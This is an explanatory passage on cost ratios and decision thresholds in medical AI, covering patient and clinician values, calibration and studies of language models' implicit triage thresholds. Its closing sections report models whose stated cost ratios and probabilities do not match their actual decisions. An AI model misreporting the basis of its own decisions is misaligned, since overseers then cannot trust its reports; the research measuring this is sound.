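A doctor's cost ratio, stated or recovered, may also differ from the patient's. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals to make the same choices between two described versions of CT colonography, a bowel scan used to screen for cancer. This method, called a discrete choice experiment, infers people's priorities from the options they choose. A false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

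The standard scan found 85% of cancers and gave 5% of healthy people a false alarm. The enhanced scan found 95% of cancers, or one more cancer per 5,000 people screened, but gave more false alarms. The researchers raised the number of false alarms step by step to find the most that each participant would accept.

The median patient accepted 4,250 additional false positives to detect one more cancer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the figures were 22 and 6. The polyp figures apply the increase in the false-positive rate to all 5,000 people. Since a quarter of them would have polyps and so couldn't be false positives, the ratios should be about 17 and 4.5.

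The patients' ratio for cancer may be even higher, because 4,250 was the largest number offered and 38% of patients still preferred the enhanced scan at that point, compared with 6% of professionals. But about a third of the people who had accepted the maximum changed their minds when the researchers stressed the possible harms.

Participants learned that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, the 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies in the patients' cancer ratio would cause eight or nine perforations, and the 1,250 in the professionals' ratio would cause two or three. The ratios imply that a colonoscopy is justified when the risk of cancer exceeds 0.024% for patients and 0.08% for professionals. A person whose standard scan is clear still has a cancer risk of about 0.03%, so under the patients' ratio even that person should have a colonoscopy, and the scan would serve no purpose.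 Some patients might want that, but others may have been responding to the thought of a missed cancer without weighing it against thousands of procedures.

The gap between patients and professionals may reflect age as well as role, since all the patients were 55 or older and nearly all the professionals were younger. Of the 50 professionals, 20 were radiographers, who take the scans, rather than doctors.

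Patients don't always accept more harm than doctors in return for a benefit. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, drugs such as warfarin lower the risk of stroke but cause bleeding. Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues asked patients and physicians how many additional bleeds they would accept per 100 people treated for two years. On average, patients accepted 17.4 for warfarin and 14.7 for aspirin, while physicians accepted 10.3 and 6.7. But in *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy*, based on interviews with 96 patients and 96 physicians, the median in both groups was 10 additional bleeds for three fewer strokes. A system's designers therefore can't assume that patients want a lower threshold than their doctors, or correct a doctor's ratio by a standard amount.

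### Whose ratio should count?

Boone and colleagues outline the usual arguments for using clinicians' ratios and for using patients'. Clinicians order the tests and know most about their benefits and harms. They have also seen what happens after a missed cancer and after a needless colonoscopy, while many patients don't know that false positives exist. The argument for using patients' ratios is that patients undergo the tests and live with the results.

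Clinicians know better than patients how likely a perforation is, but not how much a particular patient would mind one. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that the patient should understand why it does. A doctor can meet both conditions by explaining the risks and then using the patient's cost ratio. This is harder when a patient has no clear preference or misunderstands the choice, as some of Boone's participants may have. In those cases, the clinician's ratio is a reasonable default.

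Payers have a claim to be counted because false positives use money and staff that could help other people. Boone and colleagues combine this with the argument for patients, saying that society both undergoes and pays for testing. But the person who has a colonoscopy often pays only a small part of its cost. Suppose a patient's ratio is 4,250 when she considers only harm to herself, and each false positive does other people as much harm as it does her, by delaying their care. If a missed case harms no one else, counting everyone's harm halves the ratio to 2,125.

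This argument is stronger for a public health service with a fixed budget than for an insurer that keeps what it saves. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that health insurers have begun using AI to decide which care to authorise, and that patients and clinicians have sued, arguing that opaque algorithms deny care unjustly. A low cost ratio in such a system could reflect the needs of other patients or the insurer's profits, and we couldn't tell which from its decisions alone.

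Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. Growth hormone might make him slightly taller, but it would require two years of daily injections and carry a small risk of side effects. The boy may think even 2 centimetres would be worth it, while his doctor may not, and the insurer and the drug's manufacturer may disagree as well. More evidence about the drug would not settle the disagreement, because they value the same outcomes differently.

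One response is to combine everyone's ratios, but the result depends on how much weight each group gets. When Boone and colleagues gave patients and professionals equal weight, the median for cancer was 2,250 false positives, far from the median of either group. Robertson and colleagues take the median threshold, so nobody can pull the result towards their own view by exaggerating. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, and adding more members of one group can still move it.

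A combined figure can also hide distinct groups and describe none of them well. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) surveyed 837 people about a system that matches workers with jobs. Most cared mainly about particular measures of accuracy, such as avoiding false positives, while a minority put fairness first.

Another proposal is to show users whose values a system reflects. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes labels that would report how a medical AI system decides in a set of test cases where people's values differ. A hospital could see, for example, that a system usually agrees with insurers but not with patients. The label wouldn't settle whose ratio to use, and an individual patient may disagree with most other patients.

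## How is a recovered cost ratio used to set a classifier's threshold?

Once a hospital has recovered its doctors' cost ratio, the formula 1 / (1 + cost ratio) turns it into a decision threshold for a classifier. The threshold will still be wrong if the classifier's output leads to a different action from the one the doctors were deciding about, or if its scores differ from the true risks. A sensible procedure therefore has five steps:

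1. Decide what will happen to a patient when the output is positive.
2. Choose a cost ratio, or a range of ratios, for that action.
3. Calibrate the classifier.
4. Compute the threshold from the ratio.
5. Test the classifier at that threshold on local cases with known outcomes.

No well-known deployed system has a threshold that came from a recovered ratio, although a hospital could have done this without publishing it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method, in which clinicians would review a modest number of local cases and state a target ratio, and software would find the threshold with the lowest cost on those cases. A recovered ratio could replace the stated one.

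### What a positive output triggers

A cost ratio is specific to a decision, and one classifier can inform several decisions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons at a cancer centre can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and doctors elsewhere can use it to decide whom to refer to such a centre. A needless referral does much less harm than needless advanced surgery, so the two decisions probably need different thresholds.

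The threshold can be much lower when a positive output only sends the patient to a doctor than when it starts treatment. The radiologists in the pneumonia study had an average cost ratio of 6.71, which gives a threshold of 13% if a positive output starts treatment. If it instead sends the patient to a doctor who never makes a mistake, and this review costs 0.1 units where a needless treatment costs 1, then flagging a healthy patient costs 0.1 units. Failing to flag an ill patient costs 6.61 units (6.71 − 0.1) more than flagging that patient. The ratio for the flag is therefore 66, and the threshold is 1.5%.

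Real reviewers make mistakes, which raises the threshold. If the doctor recognises 80% of the ill patients and needlessly treats 5% of the healthy ones, flagging an ill patient saves 0.8 × 6.71 − 0.1, or 5.27 units, and flagging a healthy one costs 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.15 units. The ratio falls to 35 and the threshold rises to 2.8%, still far below 13%.

These figures assume that nobody examines the patients who are not flagged. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a program used alongside radiologists who read every scan. When the program detects a possible pulmonary embolism, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an alert. If it misses a clot, the patient may wait longer and the radiologist may feel falsely reassured. Missed clots and false alarms both cost less than they would if the program worked alone,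 so a hospital would have to recalculate the ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose a calibrated classifier sorts 1,000 patients into five groups, and a positive output starts treatment. The table gives the cost of each choice at a cost ratio of 6.71, where one unit is the cost of a false positive.

| Risk | Patients | Ill | Cost if flagged | Cost if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 594 | 40.3 |
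| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 | 67.1 |
| 12% | 100 | 12 | 88 | 80.5 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 48 | 80.5 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 161.0 |

The hospital should flag the 100 patients in the last two groups, for a total cost of 251.9. At a default threshold of 50%, the software would flag only 40 patients, and the total cost would be 284.4.

Suppose the hospital's doctors refer 20% of such patients for treatment. Setting the classifier to match that rate, by flagging the 200 riskiest patients, would cost 259.4, more than using the 13% threshold. The doctors may weigh errors the same way as the designers but be less able to tell patients' risks apart. If they can't distinguish the top three groups, they are right to refer all 200 patients, whose average risk of 24% is well above the threshold. The classifier can distinguish these groups, and a designer who copied the referral rate would lose the benefit. The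 designer can apply the doctors' cost ratio to the classifier, but their referral rate also depends on how well they diagnose and which patients they see.

The recovered ratio is uncertain, and a small change in it can change which patients the hospital should flag. Above a ratio of 7.33, the hospital should also flag the 12% group, which doubles the number of flags from 100 to 200. In the pneumonia study, the middle 80% of radiologists had ratios from 5.60 to 7.91, so even radiologists with similar ratios could disagree about whether to flag this group. The choice affects workload much more than total cost. At a ratio of 7.91, flagging 200 patients costs 278.6 and flagging 100 costs 285.5, a difference of about 2%. Most classifiers give a smoother spread of scores than this one, so the number of flags would usually rise gradually with the ratio.

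### Rules that hide a cost ratio

Many developers choose a threshold without mentioning costs, but every threshold implies a cost ratio. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, algorithmic fairness and health. At the machine learning and fairness conferences, more than half of the papers on classifiers reported accuracy, the share of correct decisions. Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that guideline panels, by contrast, generally recommend thresholds other than 50% when the errors have unequal consequences, and that advice on screening for colorectal cancer implies a higher threshold for people aged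 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75.

Another common measure, F1, is twice the number of true positives divided by the number of patients flagged plus the number who are ill. In the worked example it is 0.46 for flagging 40 patients, 0.44 for flagging 100 and 0.36 for flagging 200. A developer who maximised F1 would therefore flag only the 40 patients at 60% risk, as would one who maximised accuracy.

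A target for sensitivity (the true positive rate) can instead set the threshold too low. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) sets each model's threshold to find 80% of the positive images in a validation set. In the worked example, flagging 200 patients finds only 75% of the ill ones, so a hospital with the same target would also have to flag at least some of the patients at 5% risk, which implies a ratio of at least 19. Flagging that whole group would raise the cost to 382.3 at a ratio of 6.71. Van Calster and colleagues object more generally that a target such as 90% sounds reasonable but can require very different thresholds, depending on prevalence and on how well the model separates ill patients from the rest.

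*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further, stating that its author knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. That seems too strong, because the slope condition that Metz and colleagues derived identifies the best point on the curve. But the condition requires the cost ratio and the prevalence, and someone who has the ratio and calibrated probabilities can apply the threshold directly, without the curve.

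### Decision curve analysis

A hospital that is unsure of the ratio can check whether the classifier is useful at every plausible value. The usual method is decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It plots a quantity called net benefit against the threshold:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × threshold / (1 − threshold).

Here n is the number of patients, and the last factor, the odds at the threshold, equals 1 / cost ratio. At a ratio of 6.71, each false positive cancels 0.149 of a true positive. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this factor to the exchange rate an importer needs to work out the profit on wine bought in euros and sold in dollars.

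In the worked example, the 100 flagged patients include 36 true positives and 64 false positives, so the net benefit is 36 − 64/6.71, or 26.5 per 1,000 patients. This is as good as finding 26.5 ill patients with no false alarms. At any given cost ratio, the policy with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost. The next table compares the classifier with two simpler policies, using figures per 1,000 patients.

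| Cost ratio | Threshold | Patients flagged | Net benefit of the classifier | Net benefit of flagging the 200 riskiest | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 40 | 18.7 | −2.7 | −248.0 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 100 | 23.2 | 17.6 | −123.2 |
| 6.71 | 13% | 100 | 26.5 | 25.3 | −75.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 200 | 31.1 | 31.1 | −40.0 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 400 | 46.6 | 42.9 | 32.8 |

Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. With a ratio of 3, the hospital would do slightly better by flagging nobody than by copying the doctors' referral rate. The classifier is at least as good as the other policies in every row, so people who disagree about the ratio could still agree to install it, but they would have to agree on a ratio before choosing a threshold.

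Choosing the range of ratios requires judgment. In an example about prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at a threshold of 20%, because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, or ratios from 19 to 1.5. Ratios recovered from surgeons' decisions might narrow this wide range.

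Flores and colleagues want a single score for the whole range. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, amounts to averaging the cost of errors over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. That gives weight to thresholds that no clinician would use, so they derive a version that averages only over a chosen interval. (What they call the "cost ratio" is the decision threshold here.)

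They tested it on models of breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, and published thresholds for doing so include 1.66%, 2% and 3%, which imply cost ratios of 59, 49 and 32. One of the four models, which the researchers had adapted to a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for each of the others) but the best score over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. A hospital that chose a model by its ordinary Brier score, without considering the cost ratio, could have rejected the most useful one.

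### Clinical studies that assume the ratio

Recent clinical studies tend to test a range of ratios without inferring one from experts' answers or decisions. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* evaluates a classifier of breast cell samples at thresholds from 5% to 30%, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 2.33. It specifies the action as sending the sample for expert review or tissue tests. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* covers the same range for a decision to skip a CT scan of the heart's arteries and go straight to an invasive test. It reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at five thresholds, so a cardiologist can choose among them without thinking about ratios.

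In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) compared three classifiers that screen for past misuse of prescription opioids, at cost ratios from 1 to 10. The test set had 1,937 people, 226 of whom had misused opioids.

| Classifier | False positives | False negatives | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 3 | Cost at ratio 10 |
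|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged trees, default threshold | 119 | 139 | 258 | 536 | 1,509 |
| Boosted trees | 170 | 118 | 288 | 524 | 1,350 |
| Bagged trees, tuned threshold | 207 | 110 | 317 | 537 | 1,307 |

The boosted trees have the lowest error cost at ratios between 2.43 and 4.6. Washton and Toma conclude that the tuned model is the best choice above about 3, but 3.03 is only the ratio above which it beats the untuned version. A clinic would need to know its ratio fairly well to choose between the models, and nothing in the study helps it estimate the ratio, because the panel of five experts whose priorities the study reports was hypothetical. Washton and Toma also tuned the threshold to maximise F1. A clinic that knew its ratio could set each model's threshold to suit that ratio and then compare the models again.

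Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, deal with uncertainty differently. In the United States, transplant organisations offer a donated kidney to patients in a fixed order, but they can go out of sequence if they fear nobody will accept it in time. If hard-to-place kidneys are the positive cases, leaving one in the sequence is a false negative, and taking an easily placed one out is a false positive. Pollack and colleagues reverse these labels by counting easily placed kidneys as positive. They assume that leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence is twice as bad as the other error, which is a cost ratio of 2 in the terms used here. The threshold is therefore a one-in-three chance that the first 100 offers will fail. Each of their two simple models recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the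 threshold. The system defers when neither model recommends an action or when their recommendations conflict. It deferred on 6.5% of 21,574 test kidneys.

A hospital could treat uncertainty about the ratio in the same way. Ratios from 5.60 to 7.91 give thresholds from 15% down to 11%. In the worked example, only the 100 patients at 12% risk fall between these thresholds. The classifier could handle the other 900 patients, whichever radiologist's ratio is right, and a doctor could decide about the 100.

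### Recalibration and local validation

The threshold formula is valid only if the predicted risks are accurate, and a classifier can rank patients well and still get their risks wrong. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The area under the ROC curve stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. Smaller errors can also change decisions. If the classifier in the worked example gave every patient half the true risk, the 20% group would score 10% and fall below the threshold. The hospital would flag only 40 patients, at a cost of 284.4, the same as with a threshold of 50%.

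A simple first check is to divide the number of observed cases by the number the scores predict. The halved scores add up to 32 expected cases, but 64 patients are ill, so the ratio is 2 instead of 1. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these totals, the hospital should also compare predictions with outcomes among patients whose scores are close to the threshold.

The hospital can then recalibrate the scores or, as Yamin and colleagues suggest, leave them unchanged and pick the cut-off with the lowest cost on reviewed cases. With the halved scores, any cut-off between 6% and 10% would flag the right 100 patients. If the relationship between scores and outcomes changes, the hospital has to estimate the cut-off again. Weighting missed cases more heavily during training can raise the scores, and applying a 13% threshold to those raised scores would count the cost ratio twice.

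A hospital can detect a large error with a modest sample, but not a small one. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 12%, the number who turn out to be ill will usually be anywhere from 6 to 18, so the hospital could not tell whether the group's true risk was above or below 13%. To estimate that risk to within one percentage point, it would need about 4,000 such patients, or 40,000 patients in all. Missing a small error does little harm, however, because the choice matters least, by definition, for patients close to the threshold. Flagging the 12% group by mistake adds only 7.5 units of cost.

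Selective labels are a more serious obstacle because they can leave the classifier's misses unrecorded. To find these misses, the hospital would have to follow up a random sample of patients below the threshold, preferably with extra patients from just below it. It should also check calibration separately for men and women and for different ethnic groups, because a shared cut-off applies the same risk threshold to every group only if the same score means the same risk in each.

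Prevalence needs a similar check, because a change in it can make the scores wrong even though the right threshold stays the same. Suppose the odds of the condition double among the hospital's patients, but ill patients and healthy patients each look the same as before. Every patient's odds then double. A patient who scores 12% now has a true risk of 21%, which is above the 13% threshold, so the hospital should flag that patient. It can either double the odds behind each score or keep the old scores and lower the threshold to 6.9%. But if the condition is more common only because the patients are older, and the classifier already takes age into account, the scores may still be right, and doubling the odds would make them worse. Local outcomes can show which has happened.

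### When the hospital can't act on every flag

If the hospital in the worked example can treat only 60 patients, it should choose the 40 at 60% risk and 20 of those at 20% risk. It then turns away other patients at 20% risk, as if its cost ratio were at most 4, although its doctors' ratio is still 6.71. Each extra place would prevent 0.2 × 6.71 units of harm from missed cases and cause 0.8 units from needless treatment, for a gain of 0.54 units. The hospital can compare this gain with the cost of hiring more staff. If it had replaced 6.71 with 4, the calculated gain would be zero. With 300 places, it should still treat only the 100 patients whose risk is above the threshold.

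When a flag only encourages people to seek care, the best threshold also depends on how people respond and how many places are available. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, consider 100 people who each have a 10% chance of requesting a service, or 60% if the system flags them. Flagging the 40 people at highest risk produces 30 requests on average. If there are 40 places, ten stay empty on average, so the system should flag 60 people instead. If there are only ten places and the provider fills them at random, the system should flag 30 people, because flagging more would lead lower-risk people to take places from those at higher risk.

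They simulated this with data from a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit. Their measure of benefit counts only the patients who need care and receive it, so a false positive reduces it only by taking up a place. This measure suits a harmless check-up better than a risky treatment, for which a hospital would also have to include the cost ratio.

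### How deployment changes the experts' decisions

If a hospital updates its cost ratio a few years later, its doctors will have been working with the classifier. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that introduced the embolism program site by site from 2019 to 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the emboli that the program flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second. When the program found nothing, they disagreed in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

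The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun checking them less carefully, a tendency called automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet distinguish between these explanations. They add a third, that a radiologist who rejects a correct flag could be sued. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 10.1% of scans before the program arrived and 10.3% afterwards, so none of this shows in the overall rate.

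An analyst who recovered a ratio from decisions made after a classifier was introduced could mistake deference to the classifier for a change in values. Suppose doctors with a ratio of 6.71 leave patients at 12% risk untreated. The hospital then buys a classifier with a threshold of 10%, which flags these patients, and the doctors gradually start following its advice. Their records now show treatment at 12% risk, which implies a ratio of at least 7.33. If the hospital used that figure to review the threshold, the doctors' decisions would seem to support the 10% threshold that the software company had chosen.

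Waiting for behaviour to settle may not help. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero over five years, but the 95th percentile in each year fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and rose back to about 50% by the fifth.

Rejected flags do contain some information about preferences. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes inferring preferences from clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations, but the method has to estimate from indirect signs whether each override reflects a preference or a lack of skill. For example, if 85% of highly capable clinicians accept a recommendation that one clinician rejects, the rejection is more likely to reflect a lack of skill. However, a capable clinician with unusual values could also have rejected it.

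The safest course is to collect the decisions before switching the classifier on, and to keep them. Once it is on, a hospital could hide its output in a random sample of cases, or ask doctors to record a provisional decision before they see the output. In the embolism study, nearly all of the typical radiologist's alerts arrived after the scan was open, so asking for a first impression might not have slowed anyone down much. Decisions collected in these ways would still not be entirely independent of the classifier, because doctors who have seen thousands of flags may read an unflagged scan differently.

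## What cost ratios do language models apply in triage?

When a language model advises patients to go to hospital or stay at home, its advice implies a cost ratio, even if no one chose a threshold for it. Researchers can recover this ratio more easily than a doctor's because they can give the model thousands of cases and ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other.

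### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the service that began two days later and used 60 vignettes written by clinicians. At the time, the service ran on GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, in a mode that reasons before answering.

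The vignettes covered 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played the symptoms down or talked them up, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses in total. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

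For four vignettes, the emergency department was the only acceptable answer. ChatGPT Health under-triaged these patients, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than they needed, in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time telling them to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. This rate is a weak guide to how the service handles emergencies in general, because the four vignettes describe only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) also objected that the variations barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests.

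When the physicians accepted either the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, ChatGPT Health recommended the latter 72.7% of the time. This could reflect a low cost ratio or a failure to recognise danger. In one asthma case, its explanation described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

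An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Digital Health Insights, the company argued that the service is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not single prompts. Ramaswamy and colleagues think real use is unlikely to go better, because patients give less complete information than the vignettes did. Another study gives some support for this view, as members of the public who discussed medical scenarios with chatbots chose the right next step only 43% of the time (described in Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

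### Separating risk estimates from priorities

In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues reported testing six models on the same cases: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. They ran each model at three reasoning settings, for a total of 18 configurations.

The researchers asked each configuration for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. They then fitted a logistic curve, as in the vignette studies of clinicians, to find the probability at which each configuration switched from no to yes, and converted that threshold into a cost ratio. This method does not require knowing which patients really needed emergency care, because it compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities.

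Measuring accuracy does require knowing which cases are emergencies. The main analysis used 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies, and left out 384 in which the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency, was between 0.95 and 0.99 for the main models. On a set of 1,248 cases, with the borderline ones counted as emergencies, it was between 0.88 and 0.94. The first range may overstate the models' accuracy, because all 64 emergencies are variants of the same four vignettes.

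ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the 64 emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of the other patients. With no cost ratio in the prompt, the other model families caught 94–100% and raised false alarms for 12–28%. Since all the models ranked patients well, Yamin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to implicit cost ratios rather than to diagnostic ability.

### How much can a cost ratio explain?

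The bell-curve formulas used earlier for trauma physicians allow a rough check of that conclusion. Suppose ChatGPT Health could rank patients well enough for an ROC area of 0.95. If it caught only 48% of emergencies because its threshold was high, it should have raised false alarms for about 1% of other patients, not 10%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it should have caught 85% of emergencies. The implied cost ratio, calculated using the test's mix of eight non-emergencies for each emergency, therefore depends on which of the two rates we match.

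| Assumption | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area of 0.95, matching the emergencies caught | 48% | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| ROC area of 0.95, matching the false alarms | 85% | 10% | 6.1 |
| Lower accuracy (ROC area of 0.81), matching both | 48% | 10% | 3.5 |

ChatGPT Health could therefore have acted as if a missed emergency were half as bad as a false alarm or six times as bad. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. They suggest it may not have followed one consistent cost ratio.

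Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. Lowering the threshold on the same ROC curve would have raised both rates, so something besides the threshold must have changed.

The version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not published the standing instructions and safeguards it used, so nobody can now find out what they were. The best available evidence that GPT-5-mini is a fair stand-in is that its decisions agreed with the published ones more often than any other model's did.

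The two studies also asked different questions, since ChatGPT Health could send a patient to a doctor within 24–48 hours, which is less dangerous in an emergency than staying at home. Suppose leaving an emergency at home is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but a prompt doctor's appointment would prevent half of that harm. The cost ratio for choosing the emergency department over the appointment is then 5 instead of 10, and the threshold rises from 9% to 17%. The extra option could therefore explain some of the apparent reluctance to send patients to hospital.

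### Default ratios and stated ratios

When the prompt gave no cost ratio, the default cost ratios recovered in the July study ranged from a moderate to a strong emphasis on avoiding missed emergencies. They varied substantially between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that switched to a cheaper setting could therefore unintentionally change its triage policy.

The researchers next added a cost ratio to the prompt, for example by giving a missed emergency a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1. They used seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, with correct thresholds running from 99% down to 1%.

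| Configuration | Effect of the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Recovered ratio followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at all settings | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, without reasoning | Hardly moved |

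The configurations in the last row kept high ratios whatever the prompt said. They recommended emergency care at low probabilities even when the prompt described unnecessary visits as far worse than missed emergencies. This failure is fairly safe, but it gives a hospital no control over how many patients the system sends in. A weak response to the prompt also matters when the requested ratio is high. If a model prompted to use a ratio of 100 applied a ratio of 30, it would send patients to hospital above a risk of 3.2% instead of 1%.

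Giving the models the threshold instead of the costs produced similar results, so errors in converting a ratio into a threshold do not fully explain why some configurations were unresponsive.

Older models did worse on a different set of tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis, where the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Stating the costs usually moved the recovered ratios towards the target, but GPT-5's ratios moved away from it in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved away from the target most often, and Llama 4 Scout's were the most likely to overshoot it. The later models may have done better because they follow such instructions better, or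 because a yes-or-no decision is easier to steer than one with three options.

This study also asked the models what cost ratio they would use. Their answers generally gave more weight to false negatives than their decisions did. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best choice given its own probability estimate and each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs recovered from its decisions | Recovered costs, with its probability in the prompt |
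|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

A hospital that wants to know a model's cost ratio should therefore infer it from the model's decisions instead of asking the model. This comparison favors the recovered costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, but the gap is large for three of the four configurations.

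The last column shows that decisions became more consistent when the prompt included the probability the model had given earlier. The recovered costs also changed, and the models deferred less. Supplying the correct probability had a similar effect. Predictions of its benefit that assumed only the models' estimates changed had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefit (−0.26). Letting the costs change too raised the correlation to 0.75. Anyone who adds a risk score to a model's prompt should therefore recover the cost ratio again.

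### Do the stated probabilities guide the decisions?

All of these ratios depend on the model basing its decisions on the probabilities it states. A model could give a plausible probability when asked but reach its decisions in some unrelated way. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using two tests that require no assumption about the cost ratio. They used the same four configurations and four kinds of diagnosis as the study of stated costs.

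The first test checks whether the probability reflects all the evidence behind the decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of disease, then diagnoses the disease in half of them. If the probability reflects all the evidence, the two halves should be ill equally often. If 40% of the diagnosed patients are ill but only 20% of the undiagnosed ones are, the decisions must reflect evidence that the probability left out. An analyst would place this model's threshold near 30%, which implies a cost ratio of 2.3. But any threshold between 20% and 40% would explain the decisions, so the ratio could be from 1.5 to 4.

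All 16 combinations of model and diagnosis failed this test, but most failed by a modest amount. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The second test checks whether models become steadily more likely to treat patients as ill as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever. In the other six, the results were compatible with no change between some levels of probability. Passing both tests would show only that a model's decisions look like those of someone who believes the stated probabilities, so the tests could not detect sophisticated misreporting.

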